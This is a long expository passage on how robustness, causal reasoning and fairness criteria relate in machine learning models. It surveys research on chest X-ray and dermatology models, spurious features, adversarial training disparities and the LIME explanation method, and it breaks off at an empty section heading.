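A model can give groups equal results and still treat individuals unfairly. Kusner and colleagues note that a protected attribute can have no average effect on a model's decisions even if it counts strongly against half of the people and strongly in favour of the other half.

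## When does a robust model turn out to be a fair one?

Robustness and fairness can both require a model to ignore an attribute, but not always the same one. A model that ignores the background of a photograph can still rely on a person's sex. Robustness therefore leads to fairness only when the model is robust to the protected attribute itself, including the attribute's effects on the input.

A robustness test is sometimes almost identical to a fairness test. Khani and Liang note that their robust error, the error when an attacker chooses the worst value of a spurious feature, is close to a fairness test called counterfactual token fairness. In a model that detects toxic comments, the spurious feature would be the identity term, and "I'm gay" should get the same score as "I'm straight".

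Swapping a word is easy, but nobody can change a patient's sex and retake the chest X-ray. Researchers can still check for the statistical patterns that every counterfactually invariant model must show. If A is the attribute, Y the label and f(X) the output, the two main patterns are

f(X) ⊥ A and f(X) ⊥ A | Y.

The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and "| Y" means "among cases with the same label". When A is a protected attribute, demographic parity requires the first pattern and equalized odds requires the second. These two requirements usually conflict, so it matters which one a robust model will satisfy.

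### It depends on what caused what

Veitch and colleagues derive these patterns by splitting the input into parts that A influences and a part it doesn't. An invariant model (or a counterfactually fair one, if A is a protected attribute) can use only the unaffected part, because its output would otherwise change with A. They then work out whether the unaffected part is still correlated with A in the data.

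Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, and A is the patient's sex. The label causes the input, because pneumonia produces shadows on the image. Suppose also that the women in the data have pneumonia more often than the men, perhaps because of how the hospital admits patients. Shadows will then be more common among the women, even if sex doesn't affect them directly. But shadows will be equally common in both sexes among patients with pneumonia, and also among healthy patients. A model that uses only the shadows therefore satisfies f(X) ⊥ A | Y but not f(X) ⊥ A.

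When a model predicts whether readers will find a product review helpful, the input causes the label, because people vote after reading the review. Let A be the reviewer's sentiment, which may be correlated with helpfulness because books attract both happier reviewers and more generous voters. Suppose good spelling wins votes but has nothing to do with sentiment or the type of product. A model that uses only spelling will then treat happy and unhappy reviews alike overall, so it satisfies f(X) ⊥ A but not f(X) ⊥ A | Y. Among the helpful reviews, the unhappy ones will tend to have better spelling, because they had less help from generous voters.

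Selection can reverse this result. Suppose the type of product makes no difference, but the website deletes most of the unhappy reviews that readers didn't find helpful. The unhappy reviews that remain will have better spelling than the happy ones, so f(X) ⊥ A fails. However, happy and unhappy reviews will have equally good spelling among the helpful reviews, and also among the unhelpful ones.

The theorem covers these three cases:

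| Causal direction | Further assumptions | Every invariant model satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | None | f(X) ⊥ A \| Y (equalized odds) |
| Input causes label | No selection, though A and Y may have a common cause | f(X) ⊥ A (demographic parity) |
| Input causes label | No common cause, though there may be selection; the association is purely spurious | f(X) ⊥ A \| Y (equalized odds) |

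"Purely spurious" means that, given A and the unaffected part of the input, the rest of the input provides no further information about the label. All three cases also assume that no hidden common cause links A to the unaffected part. If the input causes the label, and both selection and a common cause are present, the theorem gives no pattern.

An invariant model shows the right pattern, but a model can show the pattern without being invariant, because the patterns concern groups and invariance concerns individuals. Veitch and colleagues add that this can also happen if the data lack some values of A, or if the causal graph omits a common cause of A and the input.

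The same paper connects invariance to accuracy on new data. Suppose the correlation between A and the label changes, but the causal relationships and the overall share of each label stay the same. Under assumptions similar to those in the table, the invariant model that did best on the training data will also be the best invariant model on the new data. A model that isn't invariant could still do better, unless the association is purely spurious. If it is purely spurious, and each value of A occurs with more than one label, the invariant model has the lowest worst-case loss of any model.

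### Sex as a shortcut in chest X-rays

In *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, Makar and D'Amour (2022) apply this reasoning to diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays. They require a model's average loss to stay the same however women and men are distributed among the sick and the healthy, which they call risk invariance. This avoids the question of what a patient's X-ray would have looked like if the patient had been of the other sex.

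In the training data, 30% of the patients have pneumonia, 90% of those with pneumonia are women, and 90% of the healthy patients are men. A rule that diagnoses pneumonia in every woman and no man is right 90% of the time. An imaginary model that detects 80% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, in both sexes, is right 87% of the time. If women become half of the sick and half of the healthy, the rule's accuracy falls to 50%, but the model's stays at 87%. The model's error rates are the same for both sexes, so the mix of sexes within each label doesn't affect its accuracy.

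Makar and D'Amour prove in general that a model is risk-invariant if it satisfies a strict version of equalized odds that covers the whole distribution of its predicted probabilities. The converse holds for yes-or-no outputs scored by their errors. If a model's accuracy never depends on the mix of men and women, it must be the same when all the sick patients are women as when they are all men, so the detection rates for women and men must be equal. The same argument shows that the false alarm rates among the healthy must be equal.

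They also prove that the risk-invariant model with the lowest loss satisfies equalized odds. The proof assumes that the features the disease influences can be recovered from the image, and that the disease looks much the same in both sexes. The result wouldn't carry over to age when diagnosing a heart condition from an electrocardiogram, because the condition looks very different in a child and an adult.

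Demographic parity conflicts with this kind of robustness. In the training data, 79% of the women have pneumonia but only 5% of the men do, so the imaginary model flags 66% of the women and 13% of the men. To flag both groups at the same rate, it would have to miss more sick women or flag more healthy men.

To test the theory, Makar and D'Amour used 21,232 X-ray studies from CheXpert, a public dataset, and created the correlation by leaving out many healthy women. They trained four kinds of network: an ordinary one, one penalised for violating equalized odds, one penalised for violating demographic parity, and one designed for robustness. The robustness method removes the correlation by giving more weight to rare combinations of sex and diagnosis. Its formula gives a man with pneumonia a weight of 6.6 and a woman with pneumonia a weight of about 0.4. The method then penalises the network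 if its internal features still differ between women and men.

The ordinary network did best on patients like those in the training data, but its performance fell fastest as the mix of patients changed. The network with the demographic parity penalty came to depend on sex in the opposite direction. The robustness method did worse than the ordinary network on the original mix and better on the mixes furthest from it. It also came closer to equalized odds than the network trained directly for equalized odds.

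That last result is surprising, but Makar and D'Amour have a plausible explanation. The direct method compares women and men within each diagnosis, using small batches of 64 images. An average batch contains only about two men with pneumonia, so the comparison is very noisy. The robustness method compares all the women with all the men. But its weights can make it unstable when the groups are very unbalanced, so it won't always be the better choice.

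The experiment is a fairly easy test of the theory, because the researchers created the correlation themselves and the test data shifted only in the way the theory allows. But Makar and D'Amour also cite earlier work on text, in which methods for making classifiers robust to word substitutions reduced violations of equalized odds.

### Which fairness measure fits which bias?

In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) match three kinds of biased data to three fairness measures: demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration. Calibration requires that, among people who get the same output, the label is equally common in each group.

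With measurement error, the protected attribute affects how the label is recorded. Suppose 30% of each of two groups reoffend, but the police record 60% of the offences in group 0 and 90% of those in group 1. A perfect model flags exactly the people who reoffend, which is 30% of each group, so it meets demographic parity. It looks unfair on the other two measures when judged by the police records. Among the people it flags, 60% of those in group 0 and 90% of those in group 1 have a recorded offence. Among the people without a recorded offence, it flags 15% of those in group 0 and 4% of those in group 1.

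The other two biases come from selection. If illness and social status both affect who gets a laboratory test, a model trained on the results is subject to selection on the label, and the matching measure is equalized odds. If a bank has data only on people who chose it, and their finances and protected attribute affected that choice, the model is subject to selection on the predictors, and the matching measure is calibration.

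Anthis and Veitch checked this on a census dataset about income, to which they added an artificial protected attribute and each kind of bias. They then measured the gaps between groups for a counterfactually fair model:

| Bias added | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Selection on the label | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
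| Selection on the predictors | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

An auditor who chose the wrong measure would have found fault with a counterfactually fair model in every case.

Fairness also improved accuracy on unbiased data in two of the three cases. With selection on the label, a model that used everything was more accurate than the fair model on the biased data (87.7% against 86.1%), but the fair model was more accurate on unbiased data (86.6% against 85.7%). With measurement error, the fair model was again more accurate on unbiased data (82.0% against 80.3%). It still fell short of the 86.7% reached by a model trained on unbiased data, because removing the attribute's influence can't fully make up for wrong labels. With selection on the predictors, the models were almost equally accurate.

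The paper goes further than Veitch and colleagues by claiming that each measure is equivalent to counterfactual fairness in its context. I think this claim is too strong for models trained to meet the measure. The proof assumes "faithfulness", meaning that no causal effects cancel out, and the assumption covers the model's output. But a penalty for violating demographic parity favors models in which effects cancel out. The lender that approved 45% of each group, choosing good borrowers in one group and bad ones in the other, met demographic parity in this way. Failing a test on the right measure is therefore good evidence that a model isn't counterfactually fair, but passing is weaker evidence that it is.

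The results also assume that the association is purely spurious. Anthis and Veitch built their fair model by running an ordinary model twice on each person, once for each value of the protected attribute, and averaging the two predictions. This method fails in the car insurance example, where a driver's preference for red cars depends on both race and aggressiveness. The model that used car preference and race predicted a risk of 2X − 2A, and averaging over the two groups leaves 2X. The driver with a true risk of 1 would get a prediction of 3, or −1 if they had belonged to the other group, a gap twice as large as the one from leaving race out.

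### What if the causal graph is wrong?

A developer who assumes the wrong causal graph may enforce the wrong independence condition. Veitch and colleagues tested this on a model that predicted from a product's reviews whether it was in the "Clothing" category. The category influences the text, so the correct penalty was the one that encouraged f(X) ⊥ A | Y. Penalizing violations of f(X) ⊥ A instead made the model more sensitive to swapped positive and negative adjectives than it was with no penalty.

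The data often can't show which causal graph is right, because different graphs can produce the same percentages. Suppose a court's records show new offences for 18% of one group and 27% of another. If biased policing explains the gap, demographic parity is the appropriate fairness measure. If the records leave out more of the second group's non-offenders, equalized odds is appropriate. If poverty that results from discrimination leads to more offending, the association between group and offending isn't purely spurious, and these theorems don't identify an appropriate measure.

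Anthis and Veitch suggest methods for inferring the graph from data, but as Kusner and colleagues acknowledged, many sets of causal equations fit the same data. For some attributes, it isn't clear what the counterfactual is. Anthis and Veitch ask what it would mean for a Black defendant to be White. It could mean that his parents were White, or that his grandparents were White, and he might or might not have grown up in the same neighbourhood.

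Part of the argument holds even if the graph is wrong. A yes-or-no model with equal error rates across groups keeps its accuracy when only the mix of groups within each label changes, whatever caused the original correlation. Judging whether real shifts will be of that kind still requires the graph.

### Similar people and similar inputs

Individual fairness can be connected to robustness without a causal graph. *fAux* (2022), which proposes a test for individual fairness, defines it in nearly the same way as adversarial robustness, requiring that outputs differ by less than δ whenever two inputs are at most ε apart. However, robustness tests are meant to find abnormal inputs that fool a model, while fairness tests are meant to detect sensitivity to protected attributes.

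*Individual Fairness Revisited* (Yeom and Fredrikson, 2020) used this connection to apply randomized smoothing, a defence against adversarial examples, to fairness. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy, and outputs the share of copies that got each answer. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 600. Applicants with scores of 599 and 601 have approval chances of 0% and 100%. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, their chances become 48% and 52%, and a one-point difference in score never changes the chance of approval by more than 2 percentage points. The lender has to approve applicants at random according to these chances, because approving everyone with a chance of at least 50% would restore the cut-off.

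The amount of noise can differ between features. In one version, a feature with weight w in the similarity measure gets noise with variance 1/(2πw), so a feature that should hardly matter gets a lot of noise. Giving race a weight close to zero would almost remove its direct effect, but race could still influence predictions through proxies with larger weights.

Yeom and Fredrikson tested the method on four datasets, with weights proportional to those of a simple linear model trained on the same data. The smoothed networks were often about as accurate as the originals. On a dataset of brain recordings, the original network detected seizures with 96.6% accuracy, and some smoothed versions came within 0.2 percentage points of that. But weights derived from the data let a proxy affect predictions if it helped the linear model. Yeom and Fredrikson see their similarity measures as something for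 people to inspect and debate, which seems the right use for them.

The two requirements also differ because individual fairness limits the model's behaviour for every pair of people, while robust error is an average. A model with an average robust error of 5% could have an error of 4% in a group that makes up 90% of the population and 14% in the rest. In *No Metric Is an Island*, Buselli (2025) calls the greater vulnerability of disadvantaged groups to adversarial changes "robustness bias" and develops a training framework that takes it into account.

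### Groups that nobody has labelled

Sagawa and colleagues could train a model to do better on its worst-performing group because they knew which group each image belonged to. Developers often lack such labels. For example, a company may not record its customers' ethnicity, and a set of photographs may not have labels for their backgrounds.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) addresses the fairness version of this problem. It follows the philosopher John Rawls in focusing on the people who are worst off, as measured by the model's loss. Loss can stand in for group labels because no group that makes up at least 20% of the population, whoever belongs to it, can have a higher average loss than the worst-served 20%. Keeping that loss low therefore protects any group of at least that size, whether it is an ethnic group or a set of photographs with unusual backgrounds.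 However, the worst-served 20% may simply be mislabeled cases, and a model that concentrates on them may learn the errors.

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) describes a method that infers the groups instead. It first searches for a way to split the training data in two so that the features' correlations with the label differ as much as possible between the parts. It then trains a model to use only features that predict the label equally well in both. In the earlier example, where the core feature is right 90% of the time and the spurious one 95%, the search might separate the cases where the spurious feature is right from those where it is wrong. The spurious feature would then always be right in one part and never in the other, while the core feature would be right 90% of the time in both, so a model trained on this split would use the core feature.

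*Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) recommends the method for fairness problems without demographic data and for ordinary problems where nobody has identified the relevant groups. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) found that inferred groups could work better than handmade ones in tests on coloured digits.

The search could also find the wrong split. If it separated the cases the core feature predicts correctly from those it doesn't, the core feature would look unstable, while the spurious one would be right 95% of the time in both parts. The lender's model, if trained on that split, would keep the postcode and discard the repayment history.

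## How can a model meet one requirement and fail another?

Robustness leads to fairness only if the data arose and later change in certain ways. Otherwise, a model can meet one requirement and fail another, even when its rationale matches a standard exactly.

### A lawful rule that depends on sex

The invented hospital benefit pays women from 60 and men from 65, so a model that ignores the claimant's sex has the wrong rationale. But a model that has learned the rule perfectly is not counterfactually fair, because a man of 62 who meets the other five conditions gets nothing and would have been paid if he were a woman.

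Group measures disagree about the two models. On the age set that Steging and colleagues built, where only age and sex decide the right answer, the two models would give these results:

| | Model with both pension ages | Model with 60 for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 45% | 45% |
| Men approved | 40% | 45% |
| Ineligible women approved | 0% | 0% |
| Ineligible men approved | 0% | 8.3% |

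The lawful model meets equalized odds because it makes no errors, but it fails demographic parity. The model with a single pension age meets demographic parity but fails equalized odds. Equalized odds is measured against labels that come from the law, so it cannot reveal a fault in the law. Retraining the model to ignore sex would only make it award pensions to men who aren't entitled to them, and would not correct an unjust law.

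Medicine has similar cases. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* that sex is a causal factor in breast cancer. They suggest that a model should rely on such an attribute to the degree that it truly affects the disease, rather than ignore it.

### A good prediction of the wrong thing

A model can also predict its label well and be unfair because the label is a poor measure of what matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The model predicted what each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients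 with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The usual checks can miss the problem. For example, suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic illness on patients in group 0, but $1,500 on patients in group 1, who find it harder to see a doctor. A model predicts these costs perfectly, and everyone with a predicted cost of at least $6,000 gets extra care. Patients in group 0 qualify with three illnesses, while patients in group 1 need four.

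This model makes no errors when judged by cost, so it meets equalized odds and is calibrated for both groups by that measure. But if need is measured by illness, the model wrongly turns away everyone in group 1 who has exactly three illnesses. Withholding group membership wouldn't help if the model could use last year's bills, because the bills already reflect the difference in spending. A more accurate cost model wouldn't help either. An auditor needs a second measure of need, such as a count of illnesses, to find the fault.

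Buselli calls such problems measurement bias, citing the use of prior arrests as a proxy for criminality. The model may stay accurate for years if the spending pattern persists. But if group 1 gained better access to doctors, its costs per illness would rise and the model's predictions would be too low.

### Removing a spurious feature

The obvious remedy for a spurious feature is to remove it. Khani and Liang show that this can reduce accuracy even when the core features fully determine the answer, and that some groups lose while others gain. Seeing why takes one more core feature than their earlier example had. Let the target and the spurious feature be

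y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃.

The only training example again has z₁ = 1 and the other core features at 0, so training gives the same weights as before. The model without s has a weight of 2 on z₁, and the model with s has a weight of 1 on each of z₁ and s. The model with s now in effect predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. Its effective weight on z₂ happens to be right, but its effective weight on z₃ is badly wrong. The model without s gives both features zero weight.

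Now take two groups of people. Group A varies in z₂ but not z₃, and group B varies in z₃ but not z₂, in each case with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average squared errors are:

| | Model with s | Model without s |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 4 |
| Group B | 16 | 4 |

Removing s makes the errors equal, partly by making group A worse off. If group A is more than 75% of the population, the average error rises. (The paper's sentence about this example swaps z₂ and z₃.)

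The general condition follows from the same reasoning. Let u be the part of the target that depends on directions missing from the training data, t the corresponding part of s, and w the weight the model gives s. The model without s is wrong by u, and the model with s is wrong by u − wt. Removing s therefore increases the average squared error if

E[(u − wt)²] < E[u²],

which, for a positive w, means w < 2E[ut]/E[t²]. The training data reveal w but not the other two quantities, which depend on the people the model will meet later. Balancing the data so that s and y are independent offers no guarantee either. Khani and Liang prove that the same values of s and y can go with core features for which removal helps or with core features for which it hurts.

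They found a similar pattern in neural networks, which their theory doesn't cover. One network learned from 1,000 labelled photographs to predict whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was a separate input recording whether the person wore earrings.

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the earrings input | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
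| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the input lowers average accuracy but clearly raises worst-group accuracy. The earrings were still visible in the photographs, though, so the network may still have depended on them.

Removal did more harm in an experiment on detecting toxic comments. Hiding 17 identity terms lowered overall accuracy only from 90.1% to 89.0%. Among comments containing "gay", however, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points for harmless ones and fell by 40 for toxic ones, so the model raised fewer false alarms but missed more abuse. Part of the drop may not reflect real errors, because Khani and Liang found biased labels in the data, including a comment marked toxic for stating that a user was gay.

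Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. When the lipstick model lost hair colour as an input but kept earrings, accuracy for the earrings-only group fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

Khani and Liang's remedy uses unlabelled data. The model with the earrings input labels 50,000 more photographs, and a second model without that input learns from those labels. The second model reached 83.2% overall and kept 58.7% in the earrings-only group, so it recovered most of the lost accuracy. I find the linear version less reassuring. There, changing s no longer affects the second model's output, but the model learns to predict 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, as the first did, so it repeats the mistake that s introduced and group B's error goes back up to 16. The need for a remedy shrinks with more labelled data. In an experiment on pairs of digits, the two models' accuracies converged as the training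 set grew.

### Unequal protection from attacks

Adversarial training can protect some classes much better than others. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared it with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes with equal numbers of photographs. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
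| Error, ordinary training | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Error, adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Robust error, ordinary training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Robust error, adversarial training | 82.7% | 66.4% | 34.3% | 40.8% |

The ordinary model was equally robust across the four classes because it protected none of them from attack. Adversarial training made all four harder to attack, but cats gained the least robustness and lost the most accuracy on unaltered inputs.

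Xu and colleagues explain the gap using two classes, one more spread out than the other. In a version with a single feature, the compact class has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the spread-out class has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. Both follow bell curves and are equally common. The model picks a cut-off and assigns everything above it to the spread-out class. The cut-off with the lowest ordinary error is −0.34.

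An attacker who can shift the feature by 1 effectively moves the two classes closer together, to means of −1 and 1. The best cut-off for these shifted classes is 0.24, which is further towards the spread-out class. Moving the cut-off there misclassifies more of the spread-out class, but even a small move prevents many errors in the compact class because its cases lie so close together.

| | Cut-off at −0.34 | Cut-off at 0.24 |
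|---|---|---|
| Error, compact class | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Error, spread-out class | 12.1% | 18.9% |
| Robust error, compact class | 25.5% | 10.8% |
| Robust error, spread-out class | 25.1% | 35.2% |
| Average robust error | 25.3% | 23.0% |

In this example, minimising the average robust error lowers it by about two points but leaves the harder class more vulnerable to attack than before. The results on the photographs weren't as bad, since robust error fell even for cats.

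How much of the gap between classes is due to adversarial training depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or a difference. Xu and colleagues describe the differences under ordinary training as negligible, but the error for cats was already about six times the error for cars. Adversarial training left that ratio almost unchanged but widened the gap from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also reports that ordinary models perform differently across classes and that adversarial training tends to increase the difference.

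It would be unjust if a face recognition system were easier to fool for some ethnic groups than for others, an example Xu and colleagues give. A similar gap between cats and cars is not in itself unjust, and their experiments used only photographs of objects and house numbers.

Xu and colleagues reduced the gap by giving more weight to the classes with the highest errors and training the model against larger changes to their inputs. This cut the robust error of the worst class from 82.7% to 69.5%, while the average ordinary error rose from 15.5% to 17.0%. *GF-Score* (2026) lists some of the other training methods proposed since, including one from 2025, and offers a way to measure the disparity in an existing model without retraining or attacking it.

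### Protection from attacks can increase reliance on backgrounds

Adversarial training can also worsen the rationale. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show why with a linear model that predicts y from features x with weights θ. If an attacker may change x by up to ε, the largest squared error they can cause is

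(|y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖)²,

where ‖θ‖ measures the size of the weights in a way that depends on how one measures the attack. Adversarial training therefore rewards small weights as well as accurate predictions.

Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature always have the same value in the training data. A weight of 1 on the core feature then gives the same predictions as a weight of ½ on each. If an attack's size is the square root of the summed squared changes (the ℓ₂ norm), an attack of size ε can move the first model's output by at most ε and the second's by at most about 0.71ε, because the attacker has to split the change between two features. Similarly, Khani and Liang's model used the spurious feature s because splitting the weight between two features keeps the weights small.

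The argument fails if the limit applies only to the largest change in any one feature (the ℓ∞ norm), because the attacker can then change both features by the full amount allowed and move either model's output by ε. But if the spurious feature is three times as large as the core one, a model can rely on it alone with a weight of ⅓, and the attacker can move the output by only ε/3. The artificial task from Tramèr and colleagues is an example, since the attacker could reverse the core feature but not the larger spurious one.

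Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained networks, ten trained with an ℓ₂ limit and ten with an ℓ∞ limit, against ordinary networks of the same design. One test replaced the backgrounds of photographs with either backgrounds from the same class or random ones. Random backgrounds lowered the ordinary networks' accuracy, and they lowered accuracy more for nine of the ten ℓ₂ networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks. The largest relative loss was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network. On Waterbirds, the accuracy gap between birds on their usual and unusual backgrounds was larger than the ordinary network's for all ten ℓ₂ networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks.

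The evidence is therefore strong for one kind of adversarial training and mixed for the other, as expected from the theory. Another comparison is harder to interpret. Adversarially trained networks did disproportionately badly on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in people's homes, but not on images with added noise or blur. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to backgrounds, but ObjectNet also shows objects from unusual angles, which could make them hard to recognize whatever the background.

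They also found that a spurious feature can make a model harder to attack. They tinted the CIFAR-10 photographs slightly red or green so that the tint correlated with the class. The stronger the correlation, the more accurate the trained network was under attack, provided the test photographs had the same tints. Ilyas and colleagues traced many adversarial examples to fragile but predictive features, but the tint experiment shows that other predictive features can make a model more robust.

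Improving a model's reasons doesn't necessarily make the model more robust. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) compares two training penalties meant to improve a model's reasons. The penalty that improved their faithfulness and correctness more did not improve robustness, while the other did.

### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

A model can also be fair on its original data but not after a distribution shift. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise skin conditions on 12,024 cases from 17 sites in two US states. On new cases from the same service, its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest difference was 12.86 points.

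To find out why, they tested which parts of the data had changed. A gap in equalized odds stays the same if the distribution of images is unchanged among patients with the same condition and protected attribute. A gap in demographic parity stays the same if that distribution is unchanged among patients with the same attribute, whatever their condition. A model's error rate for a given image stays the same if the probability of each condition given that image is unchanged.

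None of these held in Colombia. The patients there were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40. Even after adjusting for age and sex, three of the 27 diagnostic categories were significantly more or less common. The images differed too. For instance, among older women with one group of skin growths, the median case had five photographs instead of three. The theorems about X-rays assumed a much simpler shift, in which only the mix of women and men among the sick and the healthy changes.

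A model's fairness can also change between units of the same medical centre. Schrouff and colleagues predicted which intensive care patients at one Boston centre would stay longer than three days. They trained the model on 80% of the 17,641 patients from general units, then tested it on another 10% of those patients and on patients from the centre's two cardiac units. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 percentage points in both the general and cardiac units, so an auditor who looked only at its size would have found no change. But patients aged 45 to 64 were among the age groups the model served worse in the general units and among those it served better in the cardiac units. The gap between the sexes grew from 1 percentage point in the general units to 2.7 in the cardiac units.

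Yang and colleagues studied the problem on a larger scale in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston to detect three conditions or report no finding. Some networks had ordinary training, and others had one of five methods for improving fairness or robustness. The researchers then tested them on five other X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They measured fairness by the gap between groups in how often a network missed illness, which is a form of equal opportunity.

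At the original hospital, the ordinary networks had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups, and several methods closed most of the gap with little loss of overall performance. But among networks that predicted whether there was nothing to find, the fairer ones had larger differences in calibration between groups.

A network's fairness at the original hospital in Boston did not reliably predict its fairness elsewhere. Yang and colleagues looked at 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a protected attribute. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were consistently more accurate elsewhere. But in five of the combinations, networks that were fairer in Boston were less fair elsewhere, and in three others the correlation was weak. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was strong for some combinations, such as fluid around the lungs and age, where it was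 0.98.

One network trained in California became less fair to women when it was tested in Boston. In California, it wrongly declared sick women and sick men healthy at rates within 0.1 percentage points of each other. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

Yang and colleagues then asked how a hospital with only its own data should choose a network. Across 42 external tests, choosing the network whose internal features carried the least information about age, sex or race led to smaller fairness gaps on average than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the hospital's own data. This is some evidence that a requirement on the rationale carries over to new data better than a requirement on outcomes. The evidence is indirect, because a network can carry information about race without using it. The reported p-values, some below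 10⁻⁹⁰, are too small to come from 42 tests alone. They were probably calculated from the 1,000 random resamplings of those tests, which would make the result look far more certain than it is.

Accuracy often drops at new hospitals too. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, reports that specificity, the share of healthy patients a model correctly clears, fell by up to 24%. A hospital that checks only for such drops could miss a change in which patients the errors affect.

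A model can become less fair when its developer updates it, even if it stays in the same hospital. Buselli's thesis calls this "unfair regression": the new version is better overall, but the errors it introduces fall disproportionately on one group. A fairness test covers only the version and patients tested.

### The conflicts side by side

"Not tested" in the table means that the study didn't measure the property.

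| Case | Is the rationale correct? | Is the model robust? | Is the model fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit model with both pension ages | Yes, by the benefit rule | Yes, if the mix of claimants changes; no, if the rule does | Yes by equalized odds; no by demographic parity or counterfactual fairness |
| Perfect predictor of health costs, used to allocate care | Yes for cost; no for medical need | No, if access to care changes | Yes by equalized odds on cost; no by equal treatment of equally sick patients |
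| Lipstick model without the earrings input (Khani and Liang) | Uncertain, as earrings remain visible | Yes, to changes in the removed input | Fairer by worst-group accuracy, but large gaps remain |
| Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model (Xu and colleagues) | Not tested | More robust on average to small changes | No, by equal robust error across classes |
| Networks adversarially trained with the ℓ₂ limit (Moayeri and colleagues) | Worse, by reliance on backgrounds | More robust to small changes; less robust to new backgrounds | Not tested |
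| Skin condition model (Schrouff and colleagues) | Not tested | No, by accuracy across age groups in Colombia | By equal accuracy across age groups, nearly in the US; no in Colombia |
| Chest X-ray networks with fairness training (Yang and colleagues) | Uncertain; some carry less demographic information | Accuracy rankings carry over; fairness often doesn't | By equal opportunity, nearly at the original hospital; often not elsewhere |

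## Can explanations show which features a model used?

Changing the postcode on loan applications shows whether a model uses it, but someone has to suspect the postcode first. An explanation that lists the features behind a decision could reveal a bad reason that nobody had suspected. SHAP and LIME made some faulty benefit networks look sound, but those networks mostly used relevant facts in the wrong way. A feature that shouldn't matter, such as the paper form, ought to be easier to spot.

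### How LIME works

Feature attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which works with any model because it only needs to run the model and record the outputs. It has four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
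2. Make many copies of the input, each with a random selection of the parts removed.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Fit a simple linear formula that predicts the model's output from the parts that are present.

The fourth step looks for the formula g with the smallest value of

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here f(z) is the model's output for z, an altered copy of the original input x, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts the copy still has. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between z and x grows, so the formula g mainly has to fit copies similar to x. To keep g readable, it may use only a limited number of parts. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

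Suppose a photograph has two patches, an animal and some snow, and a model gives a 90% probability of "wolf" when the snow is present and 10% otherwise. The formula 0.1 + 0.8 × snow + 0 × animal matches these probabilities exactly, so LIME highlights the snow.

Suppose instead that the model gives 90% only when both patches are present. No linear formula fits this exactly, but if all four possible copies count equally, the best fit gives each patch a coefficient of 0.4. A model that starts at 10% and adds 40 percentage points for each patch would get the same coefficients. The coefficients therefore don't show whether a model needs both patches together or responds to each one separately.

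Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may not be faithful if the model is very non-linear near the input. The choice of parts can also limit an explanation. For example, a list of patches cannot express that a model labels sepia photographs "retro" because of the colour of the whole image. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting the formula introduces its own uncertainty, which users should not overlook.

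Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple models for which the right explanation was known. The models used at most ten words from each product review, and LIME found over 90% of those words.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

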